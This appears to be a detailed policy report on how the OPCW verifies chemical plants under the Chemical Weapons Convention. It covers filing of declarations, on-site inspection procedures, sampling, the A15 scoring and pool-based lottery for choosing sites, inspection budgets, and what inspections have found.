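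To make filing easier, the OPCW released an electronic system in February 2020 that lets companies send data to their National Authority in the same format the authority uses to report to The Hague. Adoption of electronic tools has been uneven. A secure channel for sending confidential files has existed since July 2014, and 41 states used it for their declarations covering 2023. For the others, the 2022 handbook still includes instructions on margins and paper weight, and it warns against printing on red.

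### Late and missing filings

Every year since 1997, some states have missed the March deadline for reporting the past year's activity. The OPCW's *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2025) lists 20 late filers for 1997, a peak of 48 for 2003, and still 47 for 2007.

In November 2007 the Executive Council responded with a decision that called on all states to file on time and asked those expecting trouble to warn the Secretariat in advance. It had little visible effect at first, and between 34 and 44 states were late in each of the next five years. The number then fell to 22 for 2013 and to a low of 8 for 2018. The secure channel opened some months after the 2013 declarations were due, so it can't explain the start of that fall. The OPCW had issued its new handbook in December 2013, just before that filing season, but the timing alone doesn't show that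 the handbook reduced late filing. The number of late states jumped to 28 for the 2019 declarations, which were due in the first weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic.

By the end of 2024, 88 states had declared activity for 2023, and 68 of them, or 77 per cent, had met the deadline. This is a generous measure, because the Secretariat counts a state's whole declaration as on time if one part of it arrives on time. The figures also leave out states that had not filed by then.

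The next two years look similar. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) lists 69 states with declarable activity as on time for 2024 and 66 for 2025. Ten states on the 2024 list, including Iran and the United Arab Emirates, were missing from the 2025 list, while seven that had been late for 2024, including Belgium, were on time for 2025.

Late filings also range from one day overdue to almost a year. The 2026 note gives the date of every filing for 2024, and 21 states with declarable activity filed after the deadline of 31 March 2025. Six were no more than a week late, including Belgium, Iraq and Latvia, which were one day late. Another six were more than three months late. Indonesia filed in August, Turkmenistan in November, and Kuwait on 30 March 2026, a day before its declaration for 2025 was due.

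The number of states that file on time is a poor guide to how many plants are missing from declarations. China, the United States, India, Germany and Japan, which together have a large share of the world's chemical industry, all met the deadline for 2025. An incomplete filing from a country with hundreds of plants matters more than a late one from a country with two, but the punctuality figures can't show whether a filing is complete.

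They also leave a large group of countries unexplained. By the end of March 2026, 90 states had declared activity for 2024 and 11 had sent a "nil declaration", a statement that they had nothing to report. The other 92 members had sent neither. Most of them probably have no declarable industry or trade, and the Convention doesn't oblige them to say so. But the Secretariat can't distinguish a country with nothing to declare from one that has never looked. (Only Tonga had still not made its initial declaration at the end of 2024.)

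The Secretariat relies mainly on reminders and questions. It writes to every member each January with the coming deadline, trains officials, and offers help to governments that have trouble finding their plants. When a state that declared activity one year sends nothing the next, the Secretariat asks why, as it did with eight states for 2023. A state can warn the Secretariat in advance that it will send nothing, but few do. Only Ireland did so for 2023, and only Ireland, Nigeria and Singapore for 2025.

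The Secretariat asks a state to clarify its declaration if an error or gap makes it impossible to tell whether a site is open to inspection. It sends a reminder after 60 days and, if 90 days pass without a reply, informs the Executive Council. Beyond that, the pressure on states comes mostly from publicity, since the OPCW publishes their names and filing dates.

### Plants that should not be on the list, and plants that are missing

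States have both omitted plants they should have declared and listed plants they no longer needed to. For years, many OCPF lists contained plants that had closed or shrunk. Some National Authorities believed that leaving a site out of the annual update removed it from the list. The Secretariat read the treaty to mean that a site's last declared figures stood until the state updated them, so inspectors travelled to plants that no longer had anything to declare. In 2008 the Secretariat recommended that states replace their whole list every year instead of amending it, and most did. According to the OPCW handbook, states now replace about 99 per cent of OCPF entries annually, and fewer inspections are wasted.

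The Secretariat chooses sites for routine inspection from those that states have declared, so it cannot select a plant that was wrongly left off the list. Such a plant is harder to find than one wrongly left on, which a visit would reveal.

Some omissions come to light anyway. According to the handbook, states sometimes identify Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 sites only after they have operated for several years. The government then often declares just the latest year, and inspectors learn about the earlier years during their first visit. When this happens, the state should correct all its past declarations as far back as the records go. Inspectors also find new activities that a firm should have reported five days in advance, and others are discovered when the annual declaration on past activity doesn't match the forecast.

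Trade data can also help governments find companies they have missed. If one country reports selling a Schedule 3 chemical to another that has declared no imports, or buying one from a country that has declared no production, the second country's government has a reason to look for such a company. Customs and licensing records may then identify it.

None of this works well for OCPFs. Their declarations include no forecasts to check against later returns, and states report no national totals for unscheduled chemicals, so comparing trading partners' figures can't reveal a missing plant. The National Authority may still find one through company surveys, trade associations and other official records, or inspectors may notice one at a site they are visiting for another reason. A challenge inspection could also reach an undeclared plant, but OPCW records show that nobody requested such an inspection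 in 2024. OCPFs make up more than four-fifths of the facilities in the system, and whether they are all declared depends largely on how hard each government looks at its own industry.

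## What inspectors do at a declared plant

The general aim of an OCPF inspection is to check that the site's activities match its declaration. The particular aim is to check that the site has no Schedule 1 chemicals and, above all, that nobody there is producing them outside the treaty's separate rules for making them.

Inspectors can check each entry on the declaration against the company's records. Showing that a chemical is absent is harder, because no single document can prove it and a site may have many vessels, storage areas and laboratories to check. The treaty gives the team 24 hours to do both.

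### From notice to arrival

The Technical Secretariat must notify the state at least 120 hours (five days) before the team reaches the plant. Indian officials acknowledge the notice within an hour, according to NACWC's *Verification*, and then tell the firm when the inspectors will arrive and who they are. They also send an advance team to help the firm prepare. In Britain, an official telephones the person who files the company's declaration. The UK National Authority's guide for firms, *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, describes each later step.

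Five days' notice gives a firm time to gather its records and get the right managers on site, but it also gives the firm time to move anything it wants to hide. Member states discussed an "increase in notification days" in 2024, according to the OPCW (2025). More notice would make planning easier for hosts but leave more time for concealment.

The team usually has two to four inspectors, all full-time OPCW staff with technical training. They land at an airport that the host government has designated. British officials check their United Nations passports, their equipment and their mandate, a document from the Director-General that names the site and the aims of the visit. The equipment travels in sealed bags. The state then has 12 hours to get the team to the plant. The British escort, usually two officials and a technical adviser from the government's defence laboratory at Porton Down, stays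 for the whole visit.

### A day at the plant

The company opens the visit with a briefing, which may last up to three hours but usually takes one. Declarations don't describe manufacturing processes, so the inspectors arrive with what the UK National Authority calls "little, if any, knowledge" of the site.

Under OPCW guidance, the firm should explain what types of reaction each declared plant uses, what the equipment is made of, how staff control the plant and what safety features it has. It should also say whether the plant runs continuously or in batches, and whether it makes one product or many, and list any scheduled chemicals on the site, even in amounts too small to declare. Within about an hour the inspectors know far more about the plant than the Secretariat could learn from the form, though all of this information comes from the company.

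The inspectors can start with a tour of the site. They then propose where to go and in what order, and agree on a plan with the escorts and the company. On a large site they may split into two groups. They concentrate on the plants that make unscheduled organic chemicals, especially PSF plants. They usually also ask to see control rooms, disused plants, laboratories, warehouses, waste treatment and first-aid rooms. They don't operate equipment, but they may watch staff take a sample or count stock.

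Inspectors then use business registration documents to confirm the site's name and owner, and production records and batch logs to confirm its output. A complete list of the chemicals on site helps with the second aim. The form in the OPCW's *Revised Templates for Preliminary Findings and Final Inspection Reports* (2015) has two columns, "declared" and "verified", for the address, product codes, number of plants and output range.

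Inspectors check output only loosely because sites declare it as a range. A declaration of between 1,000 and 10,000 tonnes is correct whether the site made 1,500 tonnes or 9,500. Inspectors look at the previous calendar year and at records up to the day of the visit.

Inspectors may find something the firm has to explain, such as drums of a Schedule 3 chemical that the site never declared. Only producers have to declare a Schedule 3 site, and the firm may have bought the chemical. In that case, it can show the inspectors its purchase records. If the inspectors can't settle a question on the spot, they record it as a pending issue.

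The 24-hour limit can be extended if both sides agree. Inspectors could ask to work through the night, but they normally keep to the plant's working hours, so they may get little more than one day's work. The limit is the same for a site with one small plant as for a site with twenty plants.

### The reports

The team has up to 24 more hours to write its preliminary findings. The company and the escorts read a draft, correct mistakes and point out sensitive business information. The team leader and a representative of the state then sign the findings.

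Back in The Hague, the team leader reviews the findings with supervisors and may change the report. The final version usually reaches the British authorities within two weeks. In the United States, Bureau of Industry and Security rules give firms at least seven working days to comment on it. The report has one annex for the state's comments and another for dissent from individual inspectors.

The OPCW sorts problems into three categories:

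- A request for further information covers small errors, such as an old address or a wrong product code. The firm normally corrects them in its next declaration.
- An "issue requiring further attention" covers larger errors and omissions, such as a plant that should have been on the declaration. The state has to act, usually by correcting the declaration and sending it again.
- An "uncertainty" means that the team could not confirm compliance, either because the firm lacked or withheld records or because the inspectors did not see enough to rule out Schedule 1 chemicals.

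The UK National Authority warns firms that an uncertainty suggests to every other member state that the host country is not complying, even though it doesn't prove a violation. A British firm can also be prosecuted for keeping poor records or denying inspectors sufficient access. In India, refusing, delaying or obstructing an inspection is an offence.

### How Schedule 3 inspections differ

Schedule 3 sites get the same notice, and inspectors have the same 24 hours on site. The main difference is that inspectors must account for the declared chemical as well as confirm how much the site made. They do this with a mass balance, which compares what came in or was on hand with what went out or remains.

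Suppose a plant's records show that it made 900 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in a year. It sold 850 tonnes, sent 15 away as waste and lost 5 in handling, and its stock grew by 30. These add up to 900, so the accounts balance. If the stock had grown by only 10 tonnes, 20 tonnes would be missing, and the inspectors would want to know where they went.

Inspectors at an OCPF verify only total output, so they don't trace where the products went. This is reasonable because those products aren't on any schedule. Good accounts at an OCPF are therefore weaker evidence against misuse than good accounts at a Schedule 3 plant.

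The table adds Schedule 2 for comparison. Its sources are the UK National Authority's guide and the Bureau of Industry and Security's rules.

| | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 | OCPF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum notice | 48 hours | 120 hours | 120 hours |
| Time limit, unless extended | 96 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Past years checked | Three | One | One |
| Check on quantities | Mass balance | Mass balance | Total output |
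| Facility agreement | Normally | On request | On request |

A facility agreement is a contract between the state and the OPCW that sets the inspection procedures for one site. Negotiating one for every OCPF open to inspection would be a huge task. Without an agreement, inspectors and hosts rely on the general rules and work out the details during the inspection.

### Limits on access

At an OCPF the state has a right to managed access, which means it may protect secrets by limiting what inspectors see, as long as it still shows that the site complies. A firm might remove unrelated papers from an office, cover a piece of equipment, log off computers or let only one inspector into a sensitive area. It can also offer "random selective access", in which the inspectors choose, for example, one building or one filing cabinet from many.

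The FAS copy of Part IX of the Verification Annex also keeps the 1992 draft's rule that the two sides must agree on which records and which other parts of the site inspectors may see.

These rules would let a state block much of an inspection, but a team that can't see enough may report an uncertainty. The UK National Authority tells firms to expect inspectors to need all the records behind a declaration. It also advises them to use managed access sparingly, since routine use will arouse suspicion. The limits therefore work best for a firm that wants to keep a recipe secret and can show in some other way that it isn't making weapons.

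### Sampling

Inspectors may have samples taken at Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs to check for undeclared scheduled chemicals. Plant staff take the samples while the inspectors and escorts watch. The inspectors then analyse them on site, or nearby if the plant has no suitable laboratory. If the inspectors can't resolve an ambiguity in the results, they may send the samples to a laboratory designated by the OPCW, but only with the state's consent.

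For years the OPCW used sampling in industry only at Schedule 2 sites, where the treaty says that inspectors "shall" do it. According to the OPCW's *Progress Report on the Use of Sampling and Analysis* (2016), inspectors first tried it elsewhere in 2015, at one Schedule 3 site and one OCPF. Both host states had agreed and prepared in advance. The host of a third trial, at an OCPF in February 2016, had less preparation. The teams finished all three within 24 hours, though the OPCW said "some flexibility" from states might be necessary in more complicated cases. The trials did not test whether sampling would catch a plant that was trying to hide something.

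Sampling is still rare. The OPCW counted 11 industry inspections with sampling in 2015, none in 2021 or 2022, and 6 in 2024. Over the ten years to 2024 the total was 55, or about 3 per cent of all industry inspections. These figures don't separate OCPFs from other sites, but the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) records one OCPF inspection with sampling in Britain in 2024 and another in 2025.

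Cost seems to be the main reason more inspections don't include sampling. Sampling usually adds two inspectors to the team, and the OPCW wrote in 2016 that it would need more resources to exceed the 8 to 12 inspections with sampling it was then doing each year.

The results also need interpretation. At Schedule 2 sites, inspectors' instruments routinely showed matches with undeclared scheduled chemicals. The teams traced these matches to small amounts of impurities or to harmless compounds that gave a similar signal. The OPCW's *Sampling and Analysis LAB* nonetheless describes chemical analysis as "unambiguous evidence" that a scheduled chemical is present. A negative result covers only the place and time of the sample.

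### Protecting trade secrets

To protect trade secrets, OPCW policy limits inspectors to information that is strictly necessary for the inspection. American rules restrict the analysis of samples to checking for undeclared scheduled chemicals, unless the inspectors consult the firm and agree otherwise. When the OPCW tried out a hand-held chemical detector in industry, it found that it would have to adjust the device's library to stop it from identifying unscheduled chemicals. An inspector could then check a drum for phosgene without learning the ingredients of the firm's paint.

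During the visit the inspectors work in a locked room, which they seal whenever they leave. At the end, British escorts check that the inspectors have erased their computers' hard drives and that no document leaves the site without the company's full consent. Papers that the inspectors may need again can stay at the plant in a jointly sealed container.

The inspection report carries one of four markings: unclassified, restricted, protected or highly protected. The British authorities ask the plant to agree to the marking and recommend that it match the one on the declaration. Indian officials treat these reports as highly protected. OPCW staff may see commercially sensitive information only if they need it for their work. Britain's Chemical Weapons Act makes it a crime, with a few exceptions, to disclose information obtained under the Act without authorisation.

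Other governments can request the list of declared plants, but Part IX gives them no similar right to the inspection report, which contains more valuable details about reactions, equipment and output.

### What a visit costs the firm

Hosting an inspection mainly takes staff time. The company has to prepare the briefing, collect a year of records, escort the inspectors and provide managers who can answer technical questions. It also needs to find a secure office and, if there is sampling, about 20 square metres of laboratory space. The UK National Authority asks the plant to provide lunch so that the inspectors can keep working and leave sooner.

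A visit can take two or three days for the briefing, inspection and report, plus time to prepare. A firm may also lose output if it has to stop a process. American law requires firms to report the total cost within 90 days of an inspection, and the Bureau of Industry and Security suggests that they list staff time, record-keeping and shutdowns separately. Neither the Bureau's rules nor the British guide includes a typical cost. Inspections are probably hardest on small firms, where the person who knows the records may also be running the plant.

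### How much one day can reveal

One day may be too short, because the inspectors have to learn how an unfamiliar site works, walk through it and check a year of records. A plant that makes fifty products in batches may have thousands of log sheets, and the company chooses which staff will explain them. The host has also had five days to prepare.

A trained chemist can learn a lot from things that are hard to change in five days. The UK National Authority tells firms that inspectors commonly ask about the number, size and materials of the reactors, as well as air filters, vapour detectors, protective equipment and high-security fencing. They also ask how the site disposes of its waste and which medicines the first-aid room stocks. People who make extremely poisonous chemicals would normally need to protect themselves, so precautions far stricter than the declared products require would be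 suspicious. Waste records can also point to a chemical that isn't on the site's list.

The OPCW uses similar reasoning when it chooses Schedule 2 sites for sampling. It gives priority to plants that work in batches and make several products, because they have the equipment and capability to convert to prohibited work. Between 2006 and 2015, 78 per cent of the sites it sampled had both features.

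These clues have limits. A firm that makes very potent medicines may have good reasons for strict containment, and many legitimate plants work in batches. A government making chemical weapons might leave out some of the safety equipment if it cared little about its workers. A plant could also be complying with the treaty on the day of the visit and make something else a month later, and a longer inspection would not change that.

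Singapore Customs describes these visits as "cooperative in nature" and "not investigative", which fits the way they work. In a day, inspectors can probably notice that a small or medium-sized plant doesn't match its owner's account, if the host gives reasonable access. They are much less likely to uncover a well-hidden operation at a large plant. About 97 per cent of industry inspections in the past decade included no sampling. This may matter more than the lack of time, because sampling is the check that depends least on what the company chooses to tell the inspectors.

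## How plants are chosen for inspection, 2000 to 2026

Inspectors reach about 3 per cent of OCPFs in a year, so a plant's chance of a visit depends on how the Technical Secretariat picks that 3 per cent. The Convention requires a weighted lottery. In the FAS copy of Part IX, the Secretariat must select plant sites at random, for instance with "specially designed computer software", and must weight the draw by three things:

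1. an equitable geographical distribution of inspections;
2. the information it holds about each site's characteristics and activities;
3. proposals from member states.

Member states have never agreed on how to use the third weight, proposals from member states. Part IX left the basis for such proposals to the Conference of the States Parties and gave "regional" as its only example. One possible difficulty is that a government proposing a visit to another country's plants would seem to be accusing it of something, which random choice was supposed to avoid. The Secretariat has therefore used only the first two weights. In 2023 it still described its method as an interim measure until states agree on a definitive one.

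The first two weights often conflict. Most of the world's chemical plants are in a few countries, so a draw based on where the plants are will leave many states without a visit, while one that spreads visits evenly across states will send inspectors to many plants of little interest.

### The cap on visits to one state

No site may receive more than two of these visits a year. Each state also has a yearly limit on Schedule 3 and OCPF visits taken together. The limit is three plus 5 per cent of the sites it has declared in the two groups, or 20 visits, whichever is lower.

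| Declared sites | Three plus 5 per cent | Most visits in a year | Share of its sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 4 | 20% |
| 100 | 8 | 8 | 8% |
| 340 | 20 | 20 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 53 | 20 | 2% |

A state reaches the ceiling at 340 sites, and plants beyond that number don't increase the inspections it can receive. The countries with the largest chemical industries therefore have the smallest share of their plants inspected. India, with 679 declared facilities in 2024, is well above the 340 mark.

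The computer sometimes picks more sites in a state than the cap allows, and the Secretariat then gives the surplus visits to other states, in the order of the draw. For the 2022 plan, the OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2023) gives a correlation of 0.98 between a state's number of inspectable sites and the number of its sites drawn, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. After the Secretariat applied the cap and moved the surplus, the correlation between inspectable sites and planned visits was 0.89.

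### From the A14 score to the A15 score

In 2000, when inspections of OCPFs began, the Secretariat devised a score called A14, which it computed from each site's declaration to steer inspectors towards plants more relevant to the aims of the Convention. A high score doesn't imply suspicion. In 2007, after consultations among member states, the Director-General introduced an interim method that combined the score with a weight for geography. The Secretariat used this method for inspections from 2008 to 2011.

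In April 2008, the member states' review conference noted that it would be desirable to direct inspections towards more relevant plants, and the Executive Council recognised the need for this twice in early 2010. The Council then asked two ambassadors, Fauziah Mohamad Taib and Pieter de Savornin Lohman, to lead consultations. In June 2011 they recommended a way to target inspections better without asking states to declare anything more, which meant the Secretariat would have to make better use of the information already on the short declaration form.

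The OPCW's *Initiative by the Director-General on a Methodology* (2011) sets out the result, which took effect for visits from January 2012. It changed one factor in the score, which became A15, and it split the single pool of sites that inspectors had not yet visited into three. The formula for the score combines a constant of 1.5 with these five factors:

| Factor | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
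| N | Plants on the site that make unscheduled discrete organic chemicals, PSF plants included | The number of plants |
| M | The site's yearly output | 1 for 200 to 1,000 tonnes; 3 for 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes; 1 for 10,000 tonnes or more |
| P | Whether the site has a PSF plant | 7 if it has at least one; 1 if it has none |
| G | The type of product, by product code | 1, 3 or 7 |
| A | Time since the last inspection | 1 if there was none in the past ten years; otherwise the number of years divided by ten |

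A site with many plants scores higher than one with few, presumably because it has more equipment and more places where activity could go unnoticed.

The output factor is highest for sites with mid-range output. The OPCW does not explain why, but a site that makes more than 10,000 tonnes a year probably makes a bulk product on equipment built for that product. A mid-sized site is more likely to have the flexible equipment that worried negotiators in the 1980s.

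The PSF factor is large because the best-known nerve agents and mustard gas contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine. Part IX lets the Secretariat use its expertise to divide visits between PSF plants and other plants, unless the Conference decides the division itself. The Secretariat has done so partly through factor P.

In 2011 the Secretariat changed only factor G. It re-sorted the product codes using what its inspectors had seen at plants, so that the score would better match their view of which plants mattered. In the trade classification that the codes follow, the four groups with a value of 7 cover medicines, pesticides and certain more complex organic compounds. Soap, perfume and fertiliser get a value of 1.

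Factor A lowers the score of a site that inspectors have visited recently. If their last visit was three years before the planned one, the factor is 0.3.

All of this except the date of the last visit comes from the declaration, so gaps and mistakes in the declaration affect the score. The OPCW warned in 2011 that a late declaration could leave a site out of the draw and that a wrong one could send inspectors to an irrelevant plant. The information is also fairly old by the time of an inspection. The Secretariat made the draw for 2022 on 5 November 2021, when the latest declarations covered output in 2020. A plant inspected in December 2022 could therefore have been chosen because of what it made in 2020.

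### Four pools

Before the draw, the Secretariat ranks each state's unvisited sites by score and divides them into thirds. The top third goes into pool A, the middle third into pool B and the bottom third into pool C. It then merges the A pools of all states, and does the same with B and C. Sites that inspectors have already visited go into pool D.

The Director-General first sets aside some visits for pool D. Of the rest, 85 per cent go to pool A, 10 per cent to pool B and 5 per cent to pool C. If the Secretariat planned 120 visits and set aside 20 for repeat visits in pool D, it would draw 85 sites from A, 10 from B and 5 from C. Pools A, B and C are about the same size, so a site in pool A is on average about 17 times as likely to get a visit as one in pool C. Sites in pool C can still be chosen, and the OPCW wrote that the split "strikes a balance between targeting and the deterrence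 factor of inspections".

Because the Secretariat ranks sites within each state, a site's pool depends on how it compares with others in the same country. The top third of a state's plants go into pool A even if all its plants score low, and the bottom third go into pool C even if they all score high. If a state has only one unvisited site, the rounding rules put that site in pool B whatever its score.

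Ranking plants by state limits how well the pools can pick out the world's most relevant plants. In the 2022 plan the median score was 55 in pool A, 9 in pool B and 1 in pool C, but 14 per cent of the sites in pool A scored below 10. Ranking by state had a political advantage, because it let the Secretariat choose more relevant plants while leaving the distribution of visits among states essentially unchanged.

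A site can belong to more than one group, for example if it has both a Schedule 3 plant and plants making unscheduled chemicals. Under an approach the OPCW adopted in 2014, once inspectors have visited such a site under one set of rules, the Secretariat treats it as already visited in the Schedule 3 and OCPF draws, so it should be selected less often.

### How the draw works inside a pool

Within each pool, a site's chance of selection is the average of two parts, one for geography and one for the score.

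For the geographical part, each state earns points equal to one plus half the square root of the number of its sites in the pool:

points = 1 + √n / 2

A state with 4 sites earns 1 + 2/2 = 2 points, and a state with 400 sites earns 1 + 20/2 = 11 points. Each state's points are divided equally among its sites, so each site gets 0.5 points in the small state and 0.0275 in the large one. Based on this half of the weighting alone, a site in the small state is about 18 times as likely to be drawn.

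The square root is a compromise between giving states points in proportion to their number of sites and giving every state the same points. The first method would give every site in the pool the same chance of selection, while the second would make a site in the small state 100 times as likely to be selected as one in the large state.

The other half uses a formula of the same form. A state gets one point plus half the square root of the sum of its sites' A15 scores, and its sites share those points in proportion to their scores. Suppose the sites in both states have an average score of 25. The small state's scores add up to 100, so it gets 1 + 10/2 = 6 points. The large state's add up to 10,000, so it gets 1 + 100/2 = 51 points. A site with a score of 25 gets 1.5 points in the small state and about 0.13 in the large one. To get 1.5 points, a site in the large state would need a score of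 about 290.

So the half of the draw meant to reflect relevance also strongly favours small states. A site with a higher score is more likely to be chosen than others in the same country, but differences in industry size between countries can easily outweigh a higher score.

### The 2019 changes and the results up to 2022

The Secretariat has reported on the method's performance every year since 2013. The OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2020), which covers visits in 2019, found that the method only partly achieved its goals and recommended improvements. The number of states where inspectors visited OCPFs had fallen steadily since 2016, to 37 in 2019.

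The decline occurred because small countries ran out of unvisited plants. Once inspectors have been to all of a country's plants, none are left in pools A, B and C, and inspectors can return only for repeat visits. By 2019, three-quarters of the states with inspectable plants had few or no unvisited sites.

Some governments also complained that inspectors were returning to the same plants too soon. In 2019 the Secretariat changed the selection method. This made quick returns less likely, though still possible, and brought more states into the plan. According to the OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2021), the average gap between visits to the same plant rose markedly in the 2020 plan. Planned repeat visits also fell, from 34 for 2020 to 27 for 2021 and 16 for 2022.

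The table shows the results by year. The figures for 2021 are from the OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2022). A high-score site is one with an A15 score of 100 or more. The last column shows the number of states due any visit under Article VI, including those to Schedule 1, 2 and 3 sites.

| Year | High-score sites as a share of inspectable OCPFs | Their share of OCPF visits | States due an OCPF visit | States due any industry visit |
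|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 16% | 31% | 37 | 41 of 79 (52%) |
| 2020 | 22% | 33% | 46 | 49 of 80 (61%) |
| 2021 | 22% | 37% | 40 | 44 of 79 (56%) |
| 2022 | 22% | 40% | 41 | 42 of 79 (53%) |

From 2020 on, these figures describe planned inspections. The pandemic prevented most of the 2020 and 2021 visits, and the 2022 figures are for a list of 162 sites, although that year's budget covered only 110. The figures can still fairly be used to test the selection method, but they are a poor record of where inspectors went.

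The method steers visits towards relevant plants, but less strongly than the OPCW expected. In 2011 it expected 54 per cent of visits to go to high-score sites, but the share was 31 per cent in 2019 and 40 per cent in the 2022 plan. One reason, according to the OPCW, is that each year's visits leave fewer high-score sites unvisited.

High-score sites became a larger part of the total over the same period, so the rise from 31 to 40 per cent doesn't by itself show that targeting improved. A better measure is how likely a high-score site was to get a visit compared with any other inspectable site. It was about 2.4 times as likely in 2019, 1.7 times in 2020, 2.1 times in 2021 and 2.4 times in 2022. Targeting got worse in 2020, when more states came into the plan, and recovered as the number of states fell back. This is what one would expect if spreading visits across states competes with sending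 them to the most relevant sites, though four years of data are not enough to prove it.

Nearly all of the aim comes from the fixed split between the pools. Inside a pool, the OPCW found year after year, the score has little or no effect. In pool A, from which the Secretariat takes roughly 70 per cent of all its OCPF visits, the 2022 plan looked like this:

| A15 score | Share of the sites in pool A | Share of the visits drawn from pool A |
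|---|---|---|
| Below 10 | 14% | 25% |
| 10 to below 100 | 49% | 33% |
| 100 or more | 37% | 42% |

High-scoring sites were chosen slightly more often than they would be by chance, but the lowest-scoring sites were chosen much more often. Many of these are probably in small states, where a plant with a low score can still rank in the top third of its country's plants and the points formulas then give it a large advantage.

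In its reports on 2019 and 2020, the OPCW said the calculation should be "optimised" to favour the most relevant plants within each pool. In its reports on 2021 and 2022, it repeated the finding but not the recommendation, and concluded that the method achieves its goals.

Results are also mixed on how widely inspections are spread among states. In October 2011 the Executive Council set a guideline that at least half of the states with inspectable industry, and preferably 60 per cent, should receive an industry inspection each year. All four years reached half, but only the 2020 plan reached 60 per cent. The Secretariat had said the improvement probably wouldn't last.

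Visits were also spread slightly more evenly across regions than sites were. In the 2022 plan, the Asian group and the group of Western European and other states had about 90 per cent of the inspectable OCPFs and were due 83 per cent of the visits. Africa, Eastern Europe and Latin America had the other 10 per cent of the sites and were due 17 per cent of the visits. Luck also makes a large difference to how many visits a state is due. Among states with 105 to 160 sites, some were due two visits in 2022 and others as many as nine.

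### Relevant plants or an even spread

The argument for aiming inspections at relevant plants is that inspectors have limited time. According to the OPCW, the 137 OCPF inspections in 2024 took 1,141 inspector days, or about eight days each. A visit to a low-scoring plant uses time that inspectors could have spent at a more flexible one. If the purpose is to find or deter weapons work, it seems wasteful to give a plant that scores below 10 a better chance of inspection than one that scores 50, as happened in pool A.

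There are also good arguments for spreading visits across countries. The treaty puts equitable geographical distribution first among its weights, and all members have accepted the same duty to open their plants. A state that goes many years without an inspection may let its preparations lapse, and its neighbours lose a source of reassurance. The score is crude, too. Since the OPCW has published the factors behind it, a government that wanted to cheat could look for a plant that scores low, and that plant would be less likely to be inspected if the draw followed the score closely.

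Some governments complained about repeat inspections in quick succession and wanted relief for plants that had already been inspected. OPCW reports don't name these governments, so it is hard to say whether the division is between states with large and small chemical industries or follows some other pattern. The 2011 reform went ahead on the condition that nobody would have to declare more. This ruled out the most direct way to improve the score, which would be to ask firms about their equipment, for example whether a plant works in batches or makes several products. The OPCW already uses those two features when it chooses Schedule 2 sites for sampling.

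The shrinking supply of unvisited plants will force a choice, whatever states prefer. The OPCW expects that within a few years only four or five states will have many left. In the 2020 plan, one state had 309 unvisited sites in each of the three pools, or 927 in all. That state is presumably China, which has the world's largest chemical industry. Inspectors can make at most 20 visits there a year, and some of those must go to Schedule 3 plants and repeat inspections. They would need more than 46 years to see all 927 sites, even if the country never built another plant.

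The cap therefore limits how far the Secretariat could choose plants by relevance, because it can't move many more visits to the few states where most of the unvisited plants are. Elsewhere, inspectors will have to return to plants they have already seen. Repeat visits have some value, since a plant may have changed its products or equipment, but some governments have complained about them.

### The number of visits and the average wait

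The OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year from 2015 to 2019. From 2017 to 2019, 169 of these each year were at OCPFs. The pandemic cut the total to 82 in 2020 and 80 in 2021, and OCPF inspections fell the most. By 2021 they had dropped from 169 to 38, while inspections of scheduled sites had dropped from 72 to 42.

The total has recovered slowly, from 160 in 2022 to 196 in 2023 and 200 in 2024. To save on travel, inspectors now often visit more than one site per trip, and they made 54 such trips in 2024.

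In November 2025 the Conference of the States Parties approved 210 industry inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027, according to the OPCW (2025). The budget for all verification work, which includes weapons-related inspections, is about €33.2 million for 2026 and €34.2 million for 2027. The Conference also called on 32 states to pay overdue contributions.

India had wanted 241 visits in both years. In its *Administrative and Financial Matters*, a statement to the Executive Council, it regretted the lower number for 2026 and argued that a flat budget could pay for 241. It made the same case to the Conference in its *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025), calling 241 a return to the earlier level and suggesting the use of money left over from 2024 if funds ran short. The UK government also welcomed the return to 241 in its *Statement to the 30th Session of the Conference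 of States Parties* and described industry verification as a cornerstone of the Convention.

India's position shows that a state with a large industry doesn't necessarily want fewer inspections. The cap may make this position easier to hold, since India can't receive more than 20 Schedule 3 and OCPF inspections a year even if the total rises.

The figure for 2027 may still change because the Conference gave that year's spending only preliminary approval and planned to reassess the OPCW's finances in 2026. The Sussex Harvard Information Bank's catalogue *OPCW institutional documents* lists an Executive Council decision of 7 October 2026 on a draft budget for 2027, which would then need the Conference's approval.

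At the 2024 pace, the average wait between visits is about 32 years for an OCPF and 37 for a Schedule 3 site. If OCPFs keep the same share of inspections, their average wait would be about 31 years at 210 inspections a year and 27 at 241. A return to the earlier level would shorten the wait a little, but most plants would still rarely be inspected.

The 32-year wait is an average, and individual plants may wait much less or much longer. If every OCPF had the same chance in every draw, about 73 per cent of them would go ten years without a visit, and a few would get two or three. In practice the chances are far from equal. In a country with 1,000 declared sites, the average wait is at least 50 years, because the country can receive at most 20 visits a year.

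## What the inspections have found and what they have missed

The OPCW has never publicly reported finding banned production at a Schedule 3 site or an OCPF. Its inspectors mostly find mistakes in declarations. The OPCW says they carried out 200 industry inspections in 2024 and recorded no "uncertainty", the category for sites where they can't confirm compliance. Eleven inspections ended with an issue requiring further attention. In 108 inspections (54 per cent), the inspectors recommended that the state put more information in its declarations.

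Three of the 137 OCPF inspections went to sites that were not subject to inspection, because of errors in their declarations. At the same rate, about 97 of the 4,441 OCPFs listed as inspectable would be there by mistake, but with only three cases to go on, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 20 to 280. Inspections provide no such estimate for sites wrongly left off the list.

Trade figures disagree far more often. For 2023, member states declared 807 transfers of Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemicals above the declaration threshold, and 567 of them (70 per cent), involving 89 states, had discrepancies. Most of the discrepancies probably have innocent causes, but a diverted cargo would be hard to pick out among so many.

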